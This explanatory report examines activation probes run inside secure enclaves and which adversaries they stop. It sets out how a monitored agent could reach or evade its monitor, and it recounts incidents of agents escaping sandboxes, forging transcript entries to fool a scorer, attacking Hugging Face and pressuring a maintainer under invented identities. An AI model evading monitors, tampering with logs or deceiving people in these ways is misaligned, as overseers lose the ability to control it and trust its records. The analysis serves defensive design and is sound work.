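# Which adversaries a hardware-anchored activation monitor defends against

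## What the monitor is and what it must do to catch anything

A hardware-anchored activation monitor is a proposed safeguard for large language models that combines two existing technologies by running an activation probe inside a secure enclave. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text, and estimates from them whether the model is involved in something harmful, such as deceiving its user or helping with a cyberattack. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from all the other software on the machine, including its administrators' software. The hardware also signs a statement that identifies the code in the enclave, so that someone far away can check that the monitor was running and that nobody had altered it.

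Without such a check, others have to take a company's word that it monitors its model. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Gloria Z (2026) argues for enclaves from the position of an inspector under an international AI agreement. The inspector would rather rely on a chip than on the good faith of the inspected party.

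No published system appears to combine all the parts. The closest is the one in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), which runs a guardrail (a filter on an AI agent's text) inside an enclave and gives users a signed proof that the filter ran. Probes without enclaves are already in commercial use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their work at Google DeepMind informed the probes that now screen user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's main language model. Security researchers have long studied and attacked enclaves, mostly with other uses in mind. Any conclusion about the combination has to draw on these three bodies of work, and a result about one part does not automatically apply to the whole.

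### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. A probe is a fairly simple classifier that can recover a good deal about the text, and about what the model is doing with it, from these activations alone.

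The simplest version is the linear probe. It multiplies each entry x of the activation by a weight w, adds the results together with a constant b (the bias), and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the probe flags the text. To find w and b, developers collect examples labeled harmful or harmless, run them through the model, and save the activations at one layer. They then adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model.

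If a model's activations had only three entries, a trained probe might have weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and bias b = −1. For a token with activation x = (2, 1, 1), the weighted sum is 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.4. Adding the bias gives 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60. The probe flags this token if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. Changing one number in a settings file can therefore make the monitor miss a token it would have caught, even though the model, the text and the probe's code stay the same. Changing the bias can have the same effect. At b = −1.5 the total falls to −0.1 and the score to about 0.48, which is below the 0.5 threshold. The threshold and the parameters therefore need as much protection as the code.

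A dishonest change to the threshold is hard to recognise because there are also honest reasons to change it. Lowering the threshold makes the probe flag a larger share of the harmful runs that reach it (its recall) but also a larger share of harmless runs (its false positive rate), where a run is one request together with the model's processing of it. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold on separate validation data by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. Another developer could justify quite different weights, and therefore a different threshold.

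Real prompts contain many tokens, so detection also depends on the rule the probe uses to combine the token scores into one. Averaging over the whole prompt can dilute a short harmful passage. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains ten consecutive tokens whose totals, before the squeezing step, are 4, while the other 990 are at −1. The average is −0.95, which gives a score of about 0.28, and the probe doesn't flag the prompt. If the probe instead takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, the result is 4 and the score is 0.98. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues developed works roughly this way to avoid the dilution.

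Probes are tiny compared with the models they read. A linear probe in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) has 5,377 parameters, consistent with one weight for each entry of a 5,376-number activation plus a bias, and the largest probe in the same comparison has about 1.4 million. The model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second language model read every exchange can double the cost of serving. They get their best results from a cascade with two thresholds. It passes exchanges that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest, fewer than one in ten, to a language model for judgement. This design would also require protecting the second model.

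A probe is useful only with the model it was trained on. Activation monitors depend on the internal geometry of one checkpoint, or saved version of the weights (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026). After an update, a frozen probe may be reading vectors whose entries no longer carry the same information. An inspector therefore has to check that both the approved probe and its matching weights are loaded, because confirming the probe alone shows little.

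The monitor also needs a tap, a point in the inference software where the program copies activations as it computes them and sends them to the probe. In *GateWatch* (2026), for example, the monitors run alongside the model inside vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and read several layers and many tokens without storing the full sequence of activations. The system ran a thousand monitors at once in a stress test. A tap is ordinary software, and if it delivers anything other than the model's real activations, the probe's readings will be worthless even if the probe itself works correctly.

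### What the enclave adds

On a normal server, an administrator can change the weights, tap, probe or threshold. An enclave is meant to prevent this. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes three properties of an enclave: even the operating system's kernel cannot reach its memory, debugging features are off so nobody can use them to watch or alter the program, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

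This technology is sold mainly as a way to keep information secret. Anthropic's summary of the paper presents it as a way to make user data readable only inside servers that can be proven trustworthy, and puts the security of model weights first among the reasons to adopt it. For a monitor, which uses the same technology, it matters most that the code is unaltered. Secrecy is useful mainly because it stops others from getting the weights and the probe's parameters.

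The process begins with isolating either a single application, as Intel's SGX does, or a virtual machine, as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP do. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer with its own operating system. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models under both of Intel's schemes. They found TDX considerably easier to work with, but it requires trusting the virtual machine's entire operating system and services, while SGX needs only a minimal library. TDX therefore has a larger trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security guarantees to hold. NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, the chips that do most of a large model's computation, works only with the virtual-machine kind of isolation, so a monitor for a large model on NVIDIA chips will have to rely on the larger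 base.

Memory encryption protects the enclave's data when they leave the processor. Typically, the processor generates a key, holds it in registers that no software can read, and encrypts whatever the enclave writes to main memory. The hypervisor, the host's program for creating and managing virtual machines, still moves the data but sees only ciphertext. Gloria Z notes that it can still observe the pattern of accesses.

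Isolation alone doesn't let an outsider know what code is running inside. For that, the hardware takes a measurement, which is a hash of the code and settings it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that, in practice, changes whenever the input does. Measurement usually proceeds in stages. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference text on the subject, gives the example of a device whose read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system's kernel before starting it. The kernel can then measure an application. For an activation monitor, the chain would have to extend to the tap, the probe, the threshold and the model's weights.

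A measurement covers only what its designers include in it. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found that incomplete measurement was a major source of vulnerabilities. She thinks such gaps may be the most likely way for a design to fail. The dangerous omissions are ordinary items like feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments. If the toy probe's threshold were in an unmeasured environment variable, an operator could raise it from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing the hash. A design by the company Tinfoil closes this gap by committing to a configuration file in the measured start-up command. A small boot program that runs first then enforces the file's contents. Even a complete measurement describes the machine only at launch, and an attacker who compromises the kernel afterwards could still change files or settings.

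Attestation lets outside parties check the measurement. On request, the hardware puts the measurement in a document and signs it with a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer. If the hardware signed only the hash, someone could replay an old one or present one from a different machine. The scheme in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) addresses both problems by including a fresh random number and the enclave's communication key, so the attestation applies to the current connection. *Proof-of-Guardrail* adds a hash of the input and the response, which ties the signature to one answer. An activation monitor could do the same with a hash of the run and the probe's score.

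The verifier then checks the signature, compares the measurement with the value it expects, and decides how to act on the result. *RFC 9334* splits this work between a verifier, which appraises the evidence, and a "relying party", which acts on the appraisal, but one organisation can do both. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity", so a matching hash is informative only if someone has read the source code and can rebuild the identical program from it to get the expected value.

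The verifier's decision matters most when something valuable depends on it. If the weights are encrypted on disk and the key holder releases the key only to an enclave that passes attestation, a server without the approved monitor cannot run the model. Birkholz and colleagues list key release for a protected machine-learning model among the standard uses of attestation, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic build on a similar mechanism. This protection works only as long as nobody has another copy of the key or the decrypted weights.

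These protections cover only the processor, while the activations of a large model arise on the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how NVIDIA extends the enclave to its H100 chip. Much of the design is proprietary, so they traced calls through the drivers and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's papers and patents. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory, and a firewall keeps the host out of it. The host can observe the connection between the virtual machine and the GPU, so the sender encrypts or signs data before placing them in a shared buffer, and the receiver decrypts or checks them. The GPU has an identity key, fused into the silicon at manufacture, and signs a report containing 64 measurement records. Verification software in the virtual machine compares the records with values that NVIDIA has approved, and if they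 match, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state.

The researchers also scanned the GPU's control registers from the position of a hostile host. With the protection on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what those registers do. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. It also excludes loss of service, because whoever controls the host can always halt the machine. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that a customer who rents several linked GPUs on NVIDIA's B300 servers can check each GPU's attestation, but not the software on the host that configures the links between them.

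The protection can run with an acceptable loss of throughput. Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4–8% on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), by Asad and Grunseid of the vendor Confidential.ai, reports 1–3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. Yin and Wang of Phala, another vendor, measured losses from 1.1% to 27.6% on the B300, depending on the workload. None of the three studies included a probe.

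### A reference design

The following design adds the monitor to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's idea of weights that only the enclave can decrypt.

| Part | Function | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's parameters, in encrypted form until the attestation passes | Inside the enclave, within the measurement |
| Tap | Copies activations from fixed layers to the probe | Inside, within the measurement |
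| Probe | Computes a score from the activations, using w, b and the rule for combining tokens | Inside, within the measurement |
| Threshold | Decides which scores count as a flag | Inside, in a configuration file within the measurement |
| Alert channel | Carries signed and encrypted alerts to whoever must respond | Begins inside, crosses the operator's network, ends outside |
| Log | Records each run's score and the action that followed | Entries originate inside with a signature, storage lies outside |

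The alert channel and the log must extend outside the enclave because they have to reach people elsewhere. The host can't read or forge an encrypted and signed message, but it can fail to deliver one. Numbering the messages lets the recipient notice a gap. The enclave could also stop generating text whenever the recipient's acknowledgements stop arriving. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar device in another setting, a watchdog timer that restarts a machine if it stops receiving regular proof that the machine is working properly. With these measures, an operator who blocks alerts either reveals the interference or loses the service, but the recipient still doesn't learn what the missing alert contained.

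The probe could run on the GPU, next to the layer it reads, or on the CPU, inside the virtual machine. Both are within the enclave, so the choice affects only speed. With GPU protection on, every transfer between the two chips adds a fixed delay, whatever its size. Yin and Wang found that even a 32-byte copy from the GPU to the CPU took about 40 microseconds, compared with 17 without protection. One such copy per step would add little to the 27 milliseconds that a generation step took in one of their protected configurations. Copying separately from each layer of a sixty-layer model would add about 2.4 milliseconds, or about 9%. A design that reads many layers should therefore compute its scores on the GPU, or at least gather the activations there, and send the result in a single transfer.

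### Four conditions for stopping a harmful run

Suppose every part of this design works as its builders intend. Whether it defends against anyone is a further question, and an exact answer needs a definition. A monitor defends against an adversary to the extent that it stops the harmful runs that this adversary would choose to make, given what the adversary controls and knows. For the monitor to stop a run, four things have to happen:

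1. The run passes through the monitor (coverage).
2. The probe receives the model's true activations (integrity).
3. The probe flags them (recall).
4. Someone, or some program, acts on the flag in time (response).

The chance of stopping the run is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(stop) = P(coverage) × P(integrity | coverage) × P(flag | coverage, integrity) × P(response | coverage, integrity, flag)

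Because of the conditioning, the formula does not assume that the four factors are independent. Suppose the monitor covers 95% of the runs, the enclave delivers true activations every time, the probe flags 90% of the harmful runs that reach it, and the staff act on 90% of those flags. The product is 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77. Perfect integrity only avoids a loss, and the product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If the staff acted on only a fifth of the flags, the result would fall to 0.17 with the same enclave and probe.

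Now suppose the monitor covers 95% of the machines, but the adversary knows which 5% it leaves out and sends every harmful run to them. Coverage, as a share of this adversary's harmful runs, is 0, and so is the product, although an inspector who counted machines would still report 95%. Gloria Z describes the corresponding gap in actual hardware, where the host can start a second virtual machine with no monitor in it, and an attestation from the first gives no information about the second. In her example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, 1% of the computing power would reach 10^24 operations in about 100 days, which is the strict limit in a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed.

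An ordinary user of the same data centre, whose requests land on machines more or less at random, faces the full 95%. So one deployment can score 0.77 against one adversary and zero against another, and an average would describe neither. Where an adversary has several routes, the relevant score is the product along the route that works best for the adversary. Similarly, recall measured on a test set holds only for people who behave like those in the test set, and an adversary who can rephrase a request or influence the activations can behave differently.

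The formula covers a single run, but some adversaries can try repeatedly and need only one success. If each attempt had an independent 0.77 chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one of three attempts gets through would be 1 − 0.77³, or about 0.54. But the response to the first alert may prevent later attempts, for example if staff close an account or shut down an agent. Whether repeated attempts help the adversary or the defender therefore depends largely on the response.

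### Accuracy, tampering and the moment of the alert

Of these conditions, the enclave secures integrity through isolation and measurement, and it can raise coverage through the release of keys. It cannot improve recall. A probe that misses half of all harmful runs will miss the same half inside an enclave, and the enclave will still produce valid signatures for those wrong results.

Accuracy and protection from tampering are worth assessing separately because they matter against different adversaries. Suppose one company runs a probe with a recall of 0.9 on an ordinary server, another runs a probe with a recall of 0.5 in an enclave, and coverage and response are 1 for both. Against a user who cannot touch the server, integrity is also 1 for both, so the first company's figure is 0.9 and the second's is 0.5, and money spent on an enclave to stop this user is wasted. Against an administrator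 who is willing to switch the probe off, the first company's figure drops to 0 however accurate its probe is, while the second's stays at 0.5.

A monitor that looks good on each measure separately can still perform poorly because the measures affect one another. Suppose a service handles a million runs a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its probe has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of one in a thousand. It will raise 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alert in ten is genuine, and staff who notice this may stop checking alerts closely, which lowers the fourth probability even if no adversary does anything. Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts but also lowers recall.

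Whether the monitor prevents harm or only detects it depends on when the system responds to a high score. The probes of Kramár and colleagues examine the prompt, so the system can apply a countermeasure instead of letting the model continue. In the reference design, a gate inside the enclave would similarly hold the answer until the score is ready and withhold it if the score is too high. The gate would be part of the measured code, so a verifier could check it. However, each of the 1,000 false alarms would then deny an answer to a harmless user. If the monitor instead alerts a person, the answer has usually left the enclave before anyone reads the alert. The alert can still lead to an investigation or a ban, and may deter people who expect to be caught, but it can't take back instructions that someone already has. An attestation can cover the sending of the alert, but not what the recipient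 decides to do about it.

### The four adversaries

Four adversaries might try to defeat such a monitor, and they differ in which of the conditions they can reach.

The monitored model has no authority over the servers, but it produces the activations the probe reads, and in some deployments it can run code and use tools. The operator runs the model on servers it controls and decides which machines start, what software they load and which messages leave the building. The developer trains the model and usually the probe, so before any hardware measures the approved code, the developer has a lot of influence over what that code does. The outside attacker has no authorised control of the model or the servers, and may be a hostile user, an intruder, another customer on the same machine or a thief who has taken the weights elsewhere.

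One organisation can hold two of these positions. A developer that serves its own model is also its operator, so it both wrote the probe and controls the machines that run it.

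## Can the monitored model interfere with its monitor?

A language model by itself only computes tokens. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that carries out its requests, known as tool calls, and returns the results. An agent can edit files, run programs and send messages, so it might tamper with its monitor by switching it off, loosening its threshold or blocking its alerts. An enclave can help against tampering but not against concealment, where the monitor runs exactly as built and the activations don't reveal the harmful behaviour.

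### The argument from isolation

The case for the enclave rests on a short argument:

1. The model affects the world only through its outputs, which include its tool calls.
2. Nothing that these outputs can reach has write access to the monitor.
3. Therefore, the model cannot tamper with the monitor.

The premise about outputs is fairly safe for a deployed model. Its weights stay fixed during a run, and each step ends in a set of probabilities from which a separate program picks the next token. The activations reach the probe, but the probe only multiplies them by its own weights and never executes them. Whether the model can interfere with its monitor therefore depends almost entirely on the premise about write access. That premise has to hold for the probe, the tap, the alert channel and the log, because tampering with any one of them may be enough to let a harmful run through.

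To check this premise, a reviewer can list the tools the model can call, add every system those tools can write to or run code on, and repeat this for each added system until nothing new appears. The premise is true if no part of the monitor is on the final list. A reviewer who stops after the first step can easily get the wrong answer. In July 2026, OpenAI tested agents that had no direct internet access but could install software from an internal package store. The store could fetch files from outside, and the agents exploited flaws in it to get online. OpenAI accepts in its technical report on the incident that blocking direct access was not enough while the agents could reach shared services that had their own connections.

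Having more agents also makes it more likely that one will find a way to reach the monitor. Suppose 10,000 agents each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a flaw that gives access to it. The chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. If the agents can communicate, the others can then use it too.

If the probe runs in an enclave, an agent that takes over the host still can't write to the probe's memory. The enclave protects only against interference that goes through the host.

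### Agents that investigated their scorer

The July incident is the main reason to take tampering seriously. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks are probably impossible, because no model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents with such tasks looked for other ways to pass and found one another through the package store. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Most were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

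Two staff members of METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret strings without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They spent days trying to defeat this check. OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

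A probe that can block an answer would obstruct an agent much as this imagined scorer did, so agents might make the same kind of effort against it. The evidence for that is indirect. Where the agents discussed altering records, they aimed to mislead the automated scorer and not human reviewers, and they showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning. Nobody knows whether they would have tried to interfere with a probe they knew about. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it misled them about an attack that copies of it took part in. But the incident is not isolated, as METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

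In some parts of the July incident, agents gained enough access to alter an ordinary monitoring program on the same machine, but not a probe inside an enclave. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full administrative access to the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox, the isolated environment in which their commands ran. On 19 July, other agents gained administrative control over a cluster of machines. However, a large model's activations are normally computed on separate inference servers, so an enclave would have made a difference only if the agents had reached those servers.

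The agents also replaced a trusted software image in the package store with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it. If they had replaced the image containing the monitor, the changed measurement would have kept the model's weights locked.

Other failures had little to do with tampering. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but had mostly applied it to internal coding work and not to research runs like these. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. An enclave would not have fixed this, because it only protects a monitor that is in use. Key release could have helped, because weights that decrypt only beside an approved probe would have required the probe in the research runs too. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability would object to a probe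 that blocks answers, but they could use a version that only sends alerts.

Alerts alone would not have been enough either. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. A signed alert from an enclave would have gone to the same people, who could have made the same decision.

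The other major case is described in the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The behaviour was less widespread than the total suggests, since most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and some agents had faulty instructions that made the task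 look unsolvable by legitimate means.

An enclave would have made no difference in this case, because no agent tried to break out of its sandbox or attack AISI's systems. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the network. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise as it ran. A probe that detected the behaviour could have cut the delay from days to minutes, with or without an enclave, but no one has shown that an existing probe would have detected it.

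### Where write access can come from

The premise about write access can fail in at least five places, and the enclave protects against some of these failures much better than others.

A monitored model could interfere with its monitor from inside the enclave if both run there. The enclave protects against software outside it, but programs within it have only an operating system's ordinary protections against one another. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* acknowledges this weakness in its own system, which loads the agent into the enclave after the hardware has measured the guardrail. If the agent could run arbitrary commands there, it could bypass the guardrail while the attestation still showed the approved measurement. The paper's remedy is to accept only agents that consist of prompts and contain nothing executable, and to remove all vulnerabilities from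 the measured program. This may suit a chatbot with a few fixed tools, but an agent that writes and runs software needs a command line, and its commands then have to run on a different machine from the probe.

Even if the commands run elsewhere, the inference software still shares the enclave with the probe in the reference design. This software handles everything the model writes, including turning tokens into text and picking out tool calls. If it had a flaw that let certain outputs take control of it, the model could reach the probe without touching the host. The flaws that agents exploited at OpenAI were mostly in the package store, so they are not direct evidence about inference software, but they show how little a single repair can achieve. OpenAI closed off one flaw on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, the agents were online again through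 another, previously unknown flaw.

Alerts and logs have to leave the enclave, so the agent might be able to tamper with them on any outside system it can reach. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained forged tool calls, in which the record misrepresented what a command had done. All the forgeries the researchers noticed were small tests. Agents also realised that they could edit the log files in their own sandbox, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copies. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the forged entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, unless the graders and monitors use a different record.

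An activation monitor is less exposed to this kind of forgery than a monitor that reads transcripts, because it can score the model's activations while the model is still composing a tool call, before any tool has returned a false result. The enclave's signature prevents an agent from forging the log entry, though not from deleting it. An agent might also disable the alert channel without breaking into anything. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity took down OpenAI's package store. An alert service on the same network could fail the same way, which is a good reason for the enclave to stop generating text when it stops receiving acknowledgements.

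A model that can send messages may also be able to interfere with its monitor by influencing someone who can change the approved probe, release the key or dismiss an alert. According to Scientific American, AISI considered the pressure on the open-source maintainer its clearest example of an agent persistently trying to deceive a real person without instructions to do so. The enclave limits whom the model could usefully persuade. Persuading a server administrator to edit the threshold achieves nothing if the new measurement fails verification, so the model would have to persuade whoever approves measurements or responds to alerts. One person's refusal was enough in AISI's case, but it would be unwise to design a system that depends on the same person refusing every time.

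The monitored model may also be able to influence the language model that judges doubtful cases in a cascade. When Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse agent transcripts, they found that it often adopted the agent's perspective without questioning it. Running the judge inside an enclave would protect its weights from alteration, but the text it reads would still come partly from the monitored model.

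The last way a model could interfere with its monitor is by writing some of the monitor's code before it runs. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic article from June 2026, reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers all of Anthropic's code, and the share for monitoring software may be higher or lower. Even so, it makes it quite likely that models will write parts of the monitors that later watch them or their successors. A model that wrote part of its monitor has already had write access to that part.

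A measurement can't detect this, because it identifies the code but not who wrote it or why. If a model introduced a weakness that made the monitor skip certain runs, and the reviewers missed it, the hash of the faulty program would become the approved value. The enclave would then protect the weakness from alteration along with the rest of the program. There is no public evidence that a model has done this to its own monitor. The nearest case is probably the attempt in AISI's exercise, in which a human reviewer was the only obstacle. A person can review all of a linear probe's arithmetic in a few minutes, but the tap is harder to review because it sits inside a large inference program that changes often.

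### Separating the agent from the probe

The reference design puts the model, tap and probe in a single enclave. This protects the probe from the host, but the premise about write access is much easier to defend if these parts are separated. The model and tap can run in one enclave, and the probe, the threshold and the key that signs the alerts in another. The tap sends a one-way copy of the activations to the probe's enclave, which accepts fixed-length lists of numbers from the model's side but no commands. This leaves a compromised inference program very little to exploit. The agent's commands run on another machine, in a sandbox whose only route to either enclave is the text it returns to the model. OpenAI has adopted part of this arrangement since the incident and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes behind two independent layers of network controls.

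A channel from the probe back to the model would spoil the one-way copy, but the probe can block answers without one if the model's output leaves through the probe's enclave. The enclave can forward the output or hold it back without interpreting it. Tool calls would take the same path, so no command would reach the sandbox before the probe had scored it. A check on the action itself could run at the same point. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses an attested program for this kind of check, comparing each of an agent's actions with a policy before the action runs.

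Separating the probe from the model sacrifices some speed. At two bytes per number, an activation with 5,376 entries takes about 10.8 kilobytes, so a server generating 1,000 tokens a second would copy 10.8 megabytes a second for each layer the probe reads, which is a light load. However, a prompt of 100,000 tokens produces more than a gigabyte per layer. A probe that reads many layers is therefore better placed on the GPU beside the model, but a compromised inference program can reach it more easily there. A middle option would be to run a large probe on the GPU and a simpler one, reading a single layer, in the separate enclave.

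The tap has to stay with the model in any of these designs, so a flaw in the inference software could still feed the probe false activations. A verifier could check for this by running the same weights on a sample of the recorded text and comparing the results, allowing for small differences in the arithmetic. If it checked a random 2% of runs, it would miss any single falsified run 98% of the time, but its chance of missing all of a hundred would be 0.98^100, or about 13%. Sampling would probably expose sustained tampering, but it offers little protection against an agent that needs only one run.

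The log should be kept by another organisation, or at least under accounts whose credentials never enter the agents' environment. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package store. The key that signs alerts should therefore be generated inside the probe's enclave and never leave it. The agents' systems should not be able to read the log either, because a model that could see its own scores might learn which behaviour goes unflagged. The verifier could also require that two people who have read the code, and who don't take requests from the agents, approve any change to the monitor.

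With these choices, the premise about write access is plausible for the probe, the threshold and the log during a run if the measured code is sound, but it remains weaker for the tap. The separation also assumes that the agent hasn't taken over the accounts that manage the machines. An agent that controls a whole cluster, like the ones at OpenAI on 19 July, still can't write to the probe's memory, but it can shut down the enclaves or start other machines without a monitor. It then has an operator's powers, so the defence must also work against a dishonest operator.

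## Can the monitor read a model that has something to hide?

Separating the agent from the probe protects the activations in transit, but the model still produces them. Suppose an agent copies a customer database to a server it chose, and its activations at the layer the tap reads look like those of a routine backup. The tap copies them exactly, the approved probe gives them a low score of 0.1, the enclave signs the score, and the harmful run goes through.

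If a model cannot reach its monitor, the monitor covers the run, and someone acts on the flags, the outcome depends on the probe's recall. Recall can be high only if the activations contain some trace of what the model is hiding and the probe has learned to recognise that trace. An enclave affects neither condition. Researchers have tested this only with probes on ordinary servers, but their results, including the failures, should carry over to an enclave that runs the same weights and probe.

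### Statements the model believes to be false

A probe learns from labelled examples, and deception is hard to label because it involves an intention to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, so a detector's test score is hard to interpret.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) avoids part of this problem by choosing a narrower target, which it calls a knowing falsehood. A response contains one if it asserts a statement s that the model believes to be false, even if s is true. The paper writes the belief condition as Bel_M(¬s | C), where M is the model and C is everything that came before the response, including the model's written reasoning.

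The researchers cannot look up a language model's beliefs, so they accept three kinds of evidence for them. First, the context may state the fact plainly, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model then claims that it passed. Second, the model may give one answer under pressure and reliably give a different one without it. Third, the model may have gone through training that it could only do well in by learning the fact. The researchers call a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone exposes it, and introspective if identifying it requires knowledge of the particular model. A denial of a hidden goal is introspective, because the same words can be a lie from one model and true from another.

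Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect because the same label applies to every competent model. The training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. About three quarters of them take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", which the assistant answers with yes or no. The original answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and all four combinations occur, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting an earlier falsehood. Another 18% come from models that the researchers placed in deception games or pushed to lie, and the rest cover special cases such as misreported tool results. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, treating the judgements of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as correct.

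They trained four probes on these data without changing the language models. All four read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest averages six linear probes, one per layer, each reading a single token. Another replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. The "EFC" probe reads many tokens. It joins the six layers at each token, compresses the result to 64 numbers, and computes a score from their averages and how they vary together. The largest, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that passes information between tokens and then between layers. For Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, it has about 7.3 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 for the six linear probes together.

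### Turning an action into a statement

An agent's output is mostly commands, which are neither true nor false. The researchers therefore let the agent take a step and then append a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Their software, not the model, fills in the answer, once as "No." and once as "Yes.", and subtracts one probe score from the other. If the agent has just sent money to a stranger, "No" is false, and the agent's activations should differ from those of an agent with nothing to deny.

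In an enclave, the question and the two answers would have to be part of the measured settings, because their wording affects the result. In one of the researchers' tests, a more specific question raised a probe's performance by as much as 12 percentage points. But the method makes it easier to keep the probe in its own enclave, because the probe reads only the appended question and answer, however long the transcript is. If these take 25 tokens, with six layers of 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the data comes to about 1.2 megabytes, or 2.5 megabytes for both answers, so even the axial probe could run apart from the model.

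### Results on agents

The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of tasks in which an agent does an ordinary job for a user. In some episodes, its instructions also include a harmful side task to pursue in secret. In one SHADE-Arena scenario, the agent pays back the user's friends after a trip and tries to slip in a $5,000 transfer to someone else. Nine models each ran up to 700 episodes of SHADE-Arena, and the three largest also ran about 3,140 episodes of BashArena, which consists of programming and system administration tasks. A language model judged where the side task began. Every step from that point on counted as harmful, and all other steps, including those in honest episodes, counted as harmless.

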